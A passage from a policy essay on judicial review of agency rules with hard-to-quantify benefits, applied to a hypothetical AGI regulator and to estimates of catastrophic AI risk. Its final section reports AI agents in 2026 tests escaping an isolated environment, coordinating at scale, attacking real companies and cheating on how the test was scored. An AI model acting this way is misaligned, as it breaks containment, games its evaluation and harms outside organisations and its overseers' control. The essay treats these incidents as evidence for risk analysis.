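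The duty to answer comments extends beyond air pollution. The Clean Air Act expressly requires EPA to respond to significant comments. The APA has no such express requirement, but according to an essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation, the justices seemed to take for granted that ignoring a significant comment makes a decision arbitrary. Barrett described the duty as not "particularly demanding", since an agency may ignore comments that are speculative and give no factual basis. The difficulty for an agency is recognizing which sentence, in thousands of pages of comments, a court will later consider significant.

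### A suspension before full review

In *Ohio*, the Supreme Court decided only whether to suspend the plan while the D.C. Circuit considered whether it was lawful. The D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend it, and the challengers then asked the Supreme Court for a stay. EPA had less than two weeks to answer the applications, although such cases normally turn on a long technical record. The justices took the unusual step of hearing oral argument on the request, in February 2024, and granted it on June 27.

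The majority based its decision on who would probably win the lawsuit, because it found strong arguments on both sides of the rest of the usual test for a stay. The challengers said that complying during the lawsuit would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, if not billions, and that they could not recover the money if they won. The states added that an unlawful plan would interfere with their right to regulate their own industries, and that their businesses would have to compete with those in exempt states. On the other side, the majority mentioned the benefits of cleaner air downwind, but it did not estimate how many people would fall ill while the plan was suspended or compare that harm with the cost of compliance.

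A simple calculation shows how much depends on that choice. Let p be the probability that the challengers will win, C the cost they cannot recover if the court refuses a stay, and H the harm to the public if the court suspends a rule that later proves lawful. A stay does less expected damage than a refusal when

p × C > (1 − p) × H

If the two harms are equal, the challengers need a better than even chance of winning. If the harm to the public is ten times the harm to the challengers, they need a chance above 10 in 11, or about 91 percent. Judges do not make this calculation, and they would often have to guess at the figures. But one weighty harm can be much larger than another, so an agency defending a precautionary rule would want the court to compare them.

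Sidley's *U.S. Supreme Court Stays EPA Ozone Interstate Transport Rule* concludes that *Ohio* established unrecoverable compliance costs as an irreparable harm that can justify a stay. This goes somewhat further than the opinion, which noted the challengers' point about such costs but rested the stay on their likely success. Almost every company subject to a new rule can make the same point, since the government does not normally repay the cost of complying with a rule that a court later strikes down. Suspending a rule can also cause irreparable harm to people who get sick in the meantime.

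The timing made the stay more important. The stay blocked stricter limits in the 11 remaining states almost two months into the summer ozone season, according to E&E News' *Supreme Court blocks EPA smog control plan*. Some states also had to meet the 2015 standard by August 2024, and EPA had written the plan partly to help them do so. Barrett warned that upwind states could keep polluting their neighbors' air for several years, even if the courts eventually upheld everything EPA had done. Harvard EELP's *The Supreme Court Pauses the Good Neighbor Plan* criticized the Court for deciding important public health cases on its emergency docket, where it handles urgent requests without full briefing. The majority said it had read more than 400 pages of briefs and deliberated for months.

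### Prometheus and Seven County

Two other decisions suggest that the duty to explain is lighter than *Ohio* alone implies. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had repealed or relaxed three limits on how many broadcast stations and newspapers one company could own in a market. Despite poor data, it predicted that the change would have little effect on ownership by women and minorities. An appeals court cancelled the change because the record did not support the prediction. The Supreme Court reversed unanimously, holding that the APA places no general duty on agencies "to conduct or commission their own empirical or statistical studies". Critics had submitted studies that pointed the other way, but the justices found that the FCC had considered them and interpreted them differently (Willamette University, 2021).

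The Surface Transportation Board, a federal agency, approved an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. Opponents argued that it should have studied the effects of other projects connected with the line, including more oil drilling at one end and refining at the other. The D.C. Circuit agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed 8–0 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The justices told courts to give agencies "substantial" deference when reviewing their environmental studies (Kranz and Perls, 2025, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*). An agency does not have to study the effects of projects that are separate in time or place from the one it is reviewing.

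| Case | What the agency lacked | How it dealt with the gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prometheus* | Good data on ownership by women and minorities | Considered the sparse evidence and predicted little effect | Agency won, 9–0 |
| *Ohio* | An explanation of why the limits suited fewer states | Kept the rule in force for whichever states remained | Rule suspended, 5–4 |
| *Seven County* | A full study of related oil projects | Treated those projects as outside its review | Agency won, 8–0 |

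*Prometheus* and *Ohio* are fairly easy to reconcile, because both apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test. The FCC had answered the question about minority and female owners, although on thin evidence, while the *Ohio* majority thought EPA had not answered the question about fewer states. An agency that has poor data but admits the gap and explains its prediction is therefore in a better position than one that has good data but leaves an objection unanswered.

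*Seven County* is less useful to an agency that imposes restrictions because it concerned the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires agencies to study environmental effects but does not forbid them to approve a harmful project. The justices called NEPA a "purely procedural statute", as Greenberg Traurig's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision Limits NEPA Review Scope* notes. A court may tolerate an imperfect study more readily than an imperfect reason for imposing costs on a company. The justices also recognized that a court does not always have to cancel a project's approval while the agency fixes a flaw in its environmental study, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*. An agency could cite that point by analogy if its explanation for a rule had a gap it could easily fill.

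The FCC won in *Prometheus* when it relaxed limits, and the railway regulator won in *Seven County* when it approved a project, but the EPA lost in *Ohio* when it imposed limits. Three cases under different statutes are too few to show that the Court favors deregulation, and the liberal justices agreed with the results in *Prometheus* and *Seven County*. But an agency defending a restriction cannot count on the deference that the Court gave the FCC and the railway regulator.

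### Later challenges and the end of the plan

The Center for Progressive Reform, a group that supports stronger regulation, predicted in 2024 that *Ohio* would have little effect on other environmental cases because the majority claimed only to apply long-established rules. So far, the effect is clearer in lawyers' tactics than in appeals court rulings. Sidley advised companies to challenge an agency's factual assumptions during the comment period, since a court can block the whole rule if the agency responds poorly. In the Yale Law Journal's online forum, Lienke describes a new litigation strategy, "multiversal forum shopping", that the decision arguably made possible. Under the majority's reasoning, a challenger who wins in one court can change the facts for a case in another. Twelve states obtained relief in regional courts, and their absence from the plan became the best argument for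 suspending it in the remaining states.

EPA may face the same problem again. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in *Oklahoma v. EPA* that states could challenge EPA's rejection of their smog plans in regional appeals courts. In the E&E News article *Supreme Court raises bar for future curbs on industrial air pollution*, Victor Flatt, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, said good neighbor plans were "getting harder and harder" to carry out. Different courts can now remove states from a national plan at different times, so EPA would have to explain from the start how the plan works without them. An AGI rule that covered several kinds of system would need a similar explanation if a court might exempt one of them.

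After the change of administration in 2025, EPA began to reverse its plan. On January 30, 2026, 19 months after the stay, it proposed to approve the ozone plans of eight states: Alabama, Arizona, Kentucky, Minnesota, Mississippi, Nevada, New Mexico and Tennessee. Under President Biden, it had rejected or proposed to reject all eight. EPA found that the states had adequate data showing they did not interfere with their neighbors' air quality. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, called the earlier approach "heavy-handed", according to AP's *EPA plan would begin rolling back ‘good neighbor’ rule on downwind pollution* (2026). The Sierra Club, an environmental group, replied that the proposal would make people sicker, and a letter on the website of CHEST (2026), a society of chest physicians, defended the "enormous health benefits" that medical groups had expected from the plan.

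The Good Neighbor Plan had covered five of those eight states, and its limits there were already suspended. If EPA approves their plans, it will lose the authority to revive the federal limits in those five, according to PolicyRisk's *Interstate Transport Plan Review for the 2015 Ozone NAAQS*. EPA said it would address the remaining states in a separate action.

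## Benefits that cannot be given a number

In *Ohio*, EPA had plenty of numbers but lost because it left a question about them unanswered. By contrast, an agency guarding against a rare or poorly understood danger usually can explain the purpose of its rule but cannot put a number on the benefits. Courts have accepted this from some agencies and not from others, and much depends on why the number is missing. The agency may have ignored existing data, it may be able to give a range but no single figure, or the number may be impossible to obtain.

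Many of the leading cases come from financial regulation, where companies have challenged the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures and other derivatives.

### Numbers the agency could have obtained

In 2010 the SEC adopted a rule to help shareholders replace company directors. Shareholders who had held at least 3 percent of a company's votes for three years could put a candidate on the company's own ballot, instead of paying to print and mail a separate one. The SEC expected this to produce better boards and higher share values. Two business groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit vacated the rule in *Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011).

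Securities law requires the SEC to consider whether a rule will promote "efficiency, competition, and capital formation". Judge Douglas Ginsburg, following an earlier case, took this to mean that the SEC must determine a rule's economic effects "as best it can". The most obvious missing number was how much company money boards would spend campaigning against the shareholders' candidates. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had submitted figures from recent contests, which ranged from $4 million to $14 million at larger companies and from $800,000 to $3 million at smaller ones. The SEC answered that the costs might be lower because directors might decide not to oppose the candidates, but it had no evidence that directors ever made that choice. It did not claim that an estimate was impossible.

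A rough estimate would have taken a few minutes. The SEC expected shareholders to use the rule at 45 ordinary companies a year. If every board fought back, the Chamber's figures give these limits:

45 × $0.8 million = $36 million

45 × $14 million = $630 million

The range is wide, but it would have let the SEC ask whether better boards could plausibly be worth $630 million a year.

The evidence of benefits was also weak. The SEC relied on two studies, though it admitted that one was hard to interpret, and discounted others with unfavorable results. One of the discounted studies found that companies did 19 to 40 percent worse than their peers in the two years after dissident directors won seats. The SEC also assumed that shareholders would use the rule often when it counted the benefits and rarely when it counted the costs. That inconsistency would be hard to defend under any test. The court's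 treatment of the studies is more debatable, because the SEC had given reasons for discounting the unfavorable ones, and ten years later the Supreme Court let the FCC do much the same in *Prometheus*.

Some readers took the decision as a general demand for numbers. *The Political Economy of Financial Rulemaking After Business Roundtable*, a note in the Virginia Law Review, predicted that agencies could no longer rely on the pro forma analyses they had produced since the early 1980s. The Fifth Circuit later read the case more narrowly, but it also ruled against the SEC.

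The Fifth Circuit's *Chamber of Commerce v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2023) concerned companies that buy back their own shares. The SEC worried that executives might use buybacks to reach the earnings targets that trigger their bonuses. Its rule required companies to give their reasons for each buyback and to report their daily purchases once a quarter. The SEC wrote that it could not quantify many of the effects, and it asked the public for data that would help. Business groups sent three suggestions:

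- use existing databases on executive pay to find out how many bonus plans depend on earnings per share;
- repeat, with American data, a British study of how often buybacks had triggered bonuses;
- study how investors and share prices react in countries where companies disclose buybacks more often.

The SEC admitted that it had considered none of them.

Judge Jerry Smith, who had written the asbestos decision 32 years earlier, rejected the groups' broadest claim. He held that the statute, which tells the SEC to "consider" certain effects, does not require it to quantify them whenever it can. But the SEC's only reason for not quantifying the effects was that it lacked data, and the suggestions undermined that reason. When the SEC invoked *Prometheus*, Smith replied that the FCC had asked for data and received none, whereas the SEC had asked, received some and ignored them. An agency has to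 address the data available to it, though it does not have to create data that do not exist.

Smith's second reason matters more for precautionary rules. The SEC had never shown that executives actually misused buybacks. It argued that the mere possibility left investors uncertain, and that the rule would reduce their uncertainty. Smith answered that the importance of uncertainty depends on how likely and how serious the feared event is, so the SEC had to show that improper buybacks were "a genuine problem". He required more under the APA than under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force companies to speak. Earlier in the opinion, he had found the harm "potentially real" and held that this was enough for the First Amendment. His reasoning still leaves some room for rules against unlikely disasters, because a very large harm can make a small probability worth acting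 on.

The court gave the SEC 30 days to repair the rule, which was hardly enough time to study share prices in several foreign markets. The SEC did not repair it in time, and the court vacated the rule on December 19, 2023, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had brought the case.

### Numbers the agency can only bound

An agency that cannot give an exact figure may still have to give a range. In 2005 the D.C. Circuit reviewed an SEC rule on mutual fund boards. The SEC had said it had no reliable basis for estimating certain costs, and it gave no estimate. According to the Fifth Circuit, the D.C. Circuit held that this difficulty did not excuse the SEC, which could have estimated a range for the costs. In *Business Roundtable*, Ginsburg likewise faulted the SEC for failing to choose between competing estimates or even "to hazard a guess as to which is correct".

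Break-even analysis shows how an agency can use such a range. The agency calculates how many accidents a rule must prevent to cover its cost:

accidents to prevent each year = (yearly cost − measured yearly benefits) ÷ loss from one accident

Suppose a rule requires leak alarms at fuel depots. The alarms cost $20 million a year and save $5 million worth of fuel, so to break even they must prevent $15 million a year in explosion damage. If an explosion does $300 million of damage, they must prevent an average of one every 20 years. Nobody knows how well the alarms will work, but the accident record may still be enough to decide whether the rule is justified.

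| Explosions without the rule | Share the alarms must prevent | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| One every 5 years | A quarter | The rule is probably worthwhile |
| One every 100 years | Five times the total | The rule cannot cover its cost |
| Unknown | Unknown | The calculation does not decide the matter |

The White House tells agencies to use this method in Circular A-4, its guidance on regulatory analysis. Under the 2003 version, agencies that cannot put important benefits in money should do a "threshold" analysis if the unquantified effects are likely to matter. This analysis estimates how small the benefits could be before the rule stopped being worthwhile. The Office of Management and Budget's *Issuance of Revised OMB Circular No. A-4* replaced that version in November 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* explains that the budget office rescinded the replacement in February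 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, which agencies now follow.

A company cannot win a lawsuit just by showing that an agency departed from the circular. For decades, independent commissions such as the SEC did not have to submit their rules for White House review. A February 2025 executive order ended that exemption, and the White House issued interim guidance on the change in April. An AGI authority would therefore probably have to prepare a break-even analysis for the White House even if its statute did not require one.

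Some departments have adopted their own rules on cost-benefit analysis. In April 2026 the Department of Transportation required its agencies to prepare an analysis or explain why the expected impact or the safety need makes one unwarranted, according to the National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026). An agency may still issue a rule whose measured costs exceed its measured benefits if it explains why.

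### Numbers nobody can obtain

The best-known statement in favor of agencies comes from the D.C. Circuit's *Investment Company Institute v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2013). In 2003 the CFTC had excused most mutual funds from registering with it. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, it required funds to register and report if, broadly, they committed more than 5 percent of their portfolios to derivatives trading for purposes other than hedging. The CFTC expected the reports to help regulators notice dangers to the financial system. Two business groups complained that the agency had put no precise value on preventing future crises.

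The CFTC's statute requires the agency to "consider the costs and benefits" of its actions and to evaluate them under five headings, including the protection of the public and sound risk management. The CFTC had discussed each heading, and Judge David Sentelle held that this was sufficient because "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". He noted that when Congress wants a rigorous quantitative analysis, it says so in the statute.

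The groups also objected that the CFTC lacked market data, although the rule's purpose was to collect that data. Sentelle called this a catch-22 and refused to impose it. His reasoning is more useful for defending a reporting requirement than a ban, because an agency's lack of information is part of the case for requiring reports.

A year later the same court applied the principle to a far more expensive rule. In 2010 Congress had ordered the SEC to make companies investigate and disclose whether their products contained gold, tin, tantalum or tungsten from the war zone in eastern Congo, where armed groups profited from the mines. The SEC estimated that compliance would cost $3 billion to $4 billion at first and $207 million to $609 million a year after that. It could not quantify the benefit, which was less violence in Congo. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. Securities and Exchange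 Commission* (2014), the judges unanimously rejected the challenge to this analysis, and Judge Raymond Randolph wrote that it was "difficult to see what the Commission could have done better". The benefits would arise far away, in a war with little reliable information. Congress had also already decided that disclosure would help, so the SEC could hardly decide that it wouldn't and issue no rule. Two of the three judges sided with the manufacturers on another point, holding that making companies describe products as not found to be "conflict free" violated the First Amendment.

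Randolph added that an estimate of lives saved would have been pointless, because comparing lives with dollars is an "apples-to-bricks comparison". This is the weakest part of his reasoning, because federal agencies routinely make that comparison using the value of a statistical life. At $10 million a life, the rule's initial cost equals the value of preventing 300 to 400 deaths, and its yearly cost equals the value of preventing about 21 to 61 more each year. The SEC could have pointed out that these numbers are small compared with the millions killed in the war.

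The calculation would still have left out the most important uncertainty, whether disclosure would help at all, because a break-even analysis assumes that a rule reduces the risk. Dominic Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea (2016) later found that infant deaths had risen in villages near the mines affected by the law, perhaps because families there lost income.

Sentelle had relied on *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), in which the Supreme Court reviewed the FCC's stricter policy that even a single expletive on television could violate the federal ban on indecent broadcasts. The FCC had no data on how much harm one word does to a child. Justice Scalia, writing for a majority of five, distinguished evidence that an agency can readily obtain from evidence that it cannot. He reasoned that nobody can run a long experiment in which some children hear indecent broadcasts and others are shielded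 from all of them, and that a court should not "insist upon obtaining the unobtainable". It was enough to know that children imitate what they hear. The FCC had an advantage over agencies that must first establish that a danger exists, because Congress had already judged indecent broadcasts harmful and left the FCC only to enforce the ban.

The most deferential of these decisions is *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that a permanent store for nuclear waste would release no radiation once it was sealed. No such store existed, so nobody could test the assumption. The Supreme Court upheld it 8–0. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science".

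O'Connor also had narrower reasons. The Commission had openly discussed the uncertainty. The assumption was one entry in a table of environmental effects, and the Commission had deliberately overstated the releases in other entries. NEPA, the statute at issue, also only requires agencies to study environmental harm. Agencies defending precautionary rules like to cite the case, even though the Commission used its discretion to count an unmeasured danger as zero when licensing power plants.

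### Statute, circuit or explanation

| Decision | Duty under the statute | Missing number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Baltimore Gas* (1983) | Study environmental effects | Radiation from a future waste store | Agency won |
| *Fox* (2009) | Enforce a ban on indecent broadcasts | Harm from a single expletive | Agency won |
| *Business Roundtable* (2011) | Consider efficiency, competition and capital formation | Campaign costs and the gain from better boards | Rule vacated |
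| *Investment Company Institute* (2013) | Consider and evaluate costs and benefits | Value of data in preventing crises | Agency won |
| *National Association of Manufacturers* (2014) | As in *Business Roundtable*, plus an order to issue a rule | Less violence in Congo | Agency won on this point |
| *Chamber of Commerce* (2023) | As in *Business Roundtable* | How often executives misuse buybacks | Rule vacated after a remand |

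The wording of the statutes only partly explains who won. The CFTC had the more explicit duty to weigh costs and benefits, yet it won without giving a number. The SEC lost twice and won once under the same phrase about efficiency, competition and capital formation. Kraus and Raso, in *Rational Boundaries for SEC Cost-Benefit Analysis*, found that courts had begun to demand economic findings from the SEC before Congress enacted the provisions that challengers now cite. Statutes do matter at the extremes. Better Markets (2021), a group that favors stricter financial regulation, cited the cotton dust decision in a court brief to argue that Congress uses specific language when it wants cost-benefit analysis. When Congress orders an agency to issue a rule, as it did for Congo's minerals, the agency does not have to prove that a rule is worth having.

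Differences between courts explain even less. The D.C. Circuit decided *Business Roundtable* and *Investment Company Institute* less than two years apart. Two of the three judges, Sentelle and Janice Rogers Brown, sat on both panels, and the same lawyer, Eugene Scalia, argued both cases for the business groups. The Fifth Circuit later quoted *Investment Company Institute* with approval while ruling against the SEC.

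The quality of the agency's explanation fits the results better. The SEC contradicted itself in both cases it lost. In the buyback case, it called the new disclosures valuable when describing their benefits, then suggested they would reveal little of value when describing their cost to companies. The winning agencies said what they did not know and why. But this account is slightly circular, since a judge who dislikes a rule is more likely to find its explanation poor.

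A more specific test is whether a challenger had pointed to usable data before the agency decided. In both SEC losses, business groups had submitted figures or named the databases where the SEC could find them. In the CFTC case, commenters had suggested gathering more market data, but the agency explained that they had supplied none that would justify changing the rule. Six decisions chosen for their prominence cannot prove that this made the difference. Still, an agency should treat every proposed method of measurement as a significant comment and explain why it would not work, and an agency restricting AGI should expect developers to propose several.

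It is harder to say how often courts reject rules over their economic analysis. In *Business Roundtable*, the D.C. Circuit counted three such losses for the SEC in six years, including that one. Caroline Cecot and W. Kip Viscusi (2015) studied several dozen appellate decisions and found judges quite willing to examine an agency's assumptions and to object when it concealed them. Neither source gives a failure rate for rules in general, because most rules never reach a court and many lawsuits are decided on other issues.

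### How far agencies should quantify

Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, law professors at the University of Chicago, think agencies give up on numbers much too early. In *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016), they argue that an agency should state its best estimate even when it has little data and revise the estimate as evidence arrives. When an agency issues a rule whose $100 million cost exceeds its measured benefits, it has already judged that the unquantified benefits are worth at least the difference. If it states that judgment as a number, others can compare it with the numbers behind other rules and check it later.

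The best objection to quantifying these benefits is that a number can make a guess look like a measurement, as Marshall predicted in the Benzene case. A number also gives challengers something to attack. The Fifth Circuit, for example, rejected the Consumer Product Safety Commission's cancer estimate for foam insulation. Masur and Posner can reply that a wide range with stated assumptions misleads nobody, and that judges should not penalize an agency for being candid about uncertainty, though judges have sometimes done so.

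Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations from 2009 to 2012, takes a middle position in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). He recommends break-even analysis, particularly when an agency can put an upper or lower bound on the benefit, because it makes officials say what would have to be true for the rule to be worthwhile. He concedes that without any bounds the method may show only that the rule is justified if it prevents a certain number of deaths. Critics add that an agency can simply announce that its rule will clear the threshold. This is fair, but an announced threshold is still easier to dispute than a bare assertion that the benefits justify the costs.

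*Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* (2015), by Adrian Vermeule of Harvard Law School, concerns decisions under uncertainty in Knight's sense, where nobody can attach probabilities to the outcomes. Suppose an agency must choose between two models of a danger, has no evidence favoring either, and cannot put off the decision. Vermeule argues that the choice is rational, because the agency has a good reason to pick one of the models, even though it has no good reason to pick that one over the other. He thinks courts should uphold such arbitrary choices, since an agency asked for a further reason could only invent one.

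Agencies could claim to face this kind of uncertainty whenever measurement is inconvenient. Vermeule answers that courts may still ask whether the agency looked hard enough for information. He adds that the value of looking further can be unknowable, in which case judges should accept the agency's decision to stop. His argument is persuasive for unprecedented dangers but would have excused too much in the buyback case, where the SEC had asked the public for ways to measure the effects and then ignored the ones it received. The same reasoning would also lead courts to defer to an agency that decides to do nothing.

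Other scholars object that demands for numbers systematically give the costs of regulation more weight than the benefits. Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling made this case in *Priceless* (2004). A company can get a price for a filter, but a healthy childhood or an undamaged river has no market price, and a benefit without a number tends to count as zero. Amy Sinden (2019) examined 45 major EPA rules issued between 2002 and 2015. In about four-fifths of them, EPA had left out whole categories of benefits it considered important, because it lacked the data to quantify them.

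Defenders of quantification reply that cost figures are often unreliable too. *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Conflict Minerals* (Schwartz and Nelson, 2016) examines the SEC's cost estimates item by item, including those for audits and new computer systems, and concludes that they were unreliable and deserved only a muted role in public debate. The article adds to research that questions how far courts trust such analyses. But if courts insist on numbers and the cost figures come mostly from the companies that oppose a rule, errors in those figures may make the bias worse.

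The defenders have a better reply in the history of lead in gasoline. EPA won *Ethyl* in 1976 without a full cost-benefit analysis. In 1985, under a president who wanted less regulation, it cut the limit to a tenth of a gram per gallon. A large part of the case for the cut was EPA's calculation that the health benefits far exceeded the costs. Benefit estimates have also supported strict limits on fine particles, and reducing those particles accounts for most of the dollar benefits of many air pollution rules.

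That may be why the two sides partly switched positions in 2026. On January 15, in a rule on turbines, EPA said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cleaner air while it looked for better methods. It reasoned that the old figures suggested more certainty than the science allowed, but it would still count the tons of pollution avoided. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) describes a fierce reaction from supporters of regulation, some of whom accused EPA of valuing human life at zero. According to the article, the change affects the analysis done for the White House and does not rewrite the Clean Air Act. But because EPA had published such values for years, it would have difficulty arguing in court that these benefits are immeasurable in the way that preventing a financial crisis is. It could argue that its own estimates were too uncertain to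 use, but a challenger would answer that EPA could report them as a range.

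## Putting the risk from AGI into numbers

Judges are more forgiving of a missing number when the agency has looked for one and can explain why it found none. At the end of 2026, an AGI authority looking for a number would find surveys of AI researchers, forecasts, a few risk models, and reports of AI agents that broke into real companies during tests. It could not measure how often AI causes catastrophes, because AI has not caused one.

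### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey, run by the research group AI Impacts, asked researchers in 2023 how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not release the results until September 2026. The 1,489 people who answered the question that time gave a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18 percent, according to SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Only about a tenth of the researchers invited took part in the survey.

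The median doubled, but changing the wording of a question can also double it. In 2023, AI Impacts asked another group about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by human inability to control AI. Their median was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for the broader question, even though the broader question covered every such case.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction at all steers attention toward it. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when other researchers asked AI scientists an open question about their worries, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main one. This is compatible with the survey's results, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about fraud or unemployment. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts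 replies that critics underestimate how robust its method is.

An authority would also have to be careful about whose estimates it quotes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5 percent among people who came to a public event on AI risk at Harvard, three times the researchers' mean. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects individual estimates ranging from less than 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 percent (Roman Yampolskiy). Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His job gives him information that outsiders lack, but he has no past cases to check his estimate against.

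Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question, and their median answer was also 10 percent. Nearly a fifth of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so an authority that cited the models would probably count the same human opinions twice.

### Forecasting panels

The AI Impacts question set no deadline. Forecasting panels specify a date and a death toll, which makes their answers easier to use in a cost-benefit calculation. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave a median of about 2 percent. The organizers later scored the short-term questions whose deadlines had passed and found the two groups about equally accurate, so the results gave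 little reason to prefer either group's estimate.

The organizers now run a standing panel, which answered similar questions between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimates for two scenarios. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the estimated chance of a catastrophe on this scale is 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, the estimates for the same years are 1, 5 and 10 percent.

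The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. The forecasts would support an authority whose statute covered accidents of that size much better than one that could act only against extinction.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. On average, the experts gave a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody added safeguards, and 12 percent if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The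 difference is useful to a regulator, who needs to know how much a rule would reduce the risk as well as how large the risk is. But the researchers did not specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

The study's definition of catastrophe is also very broad, covering more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or harm to society on the scale of a worldwide collapse of democracy. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", but a purely financial disaster would also meet the definition. Valued at $13 million a life, a million deaths are a loss of $13 trillion, 130 times the financial threshold. The researchers caution that the percentages summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

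| Source | Date of answers | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Persuasion tournament | 2022 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity, by 2100 | 2% (superforecasters), 12% (AI experts) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | Same event, by 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid progress) |
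| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, by 2030 | 21.5%, or 12% with safeguards |

### Risk models

In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the Delphi study, said that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks of this size as intolerable. Engineers in those industries can estimate the chance of an accident partly from how often pumps, valves and engines fail. Some researchers are trying to build similar models for AI. Anna Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapted the nuclear industry's method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Assessors trace how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, then estimate how likely and how severe each harm is.

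The most detailed attempts concern cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Steve Barrett and colleagues modeled nine kinds of attack. In simplified form, each model multiplies four factors:

expected loss = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per attack

Human experts, and language models standing in for experts, estimated how much AI with a given score on hacking tests would change these factors. The modelers then ran simulations to see how uncertainty in each factor affected the total. This method suits cybercrime because modelers can start with figures on real victims and losses. Nobody has comparable figures for a model of AI taking control from humans.

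Biological attacks fall between the two. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median expert expected safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders to lower that to 0.4 percent. This reduction would prevent at least 1,100 expected deaths a year, worth about $14 billion at $13 million per death. An AGI authority would need a similar estimate for its own rule, but the study covers people who misuse AI, not AI that escapes human control.

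More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which appeared in February. According to the report, there are early signs of the abilities that loss of control would require, but current systems do not have enough of them. It describes wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is and gives no overall probability. An authority could cite the report as evidence that the danger has serious scientific support and that the authority's own failure to produce a number is not simply laziness. The report was finished before the year's most striking incidents.

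### Attacks on real companies during tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. SMARTmania reports that they found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and cheat on it. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

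These incidents are strong evidence for one feared mechanism, in which agents leave a test environment, cooperate on a large scale and attack a real target in pursuit of a goal that nobody meant to give them. Before 2026, an AI developer commenting on a rule could have called this science fiction.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about the probability of a catastrophe. Nobody died. To calculate even the rate of such break-ins, someone would have to count the comparable tests that ended without one. A catastrophe also requires several further steps:

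P(catastrophe) = P(agents escape) × P(nobody stops them in time) × P(they can and do kill on a mass scale)

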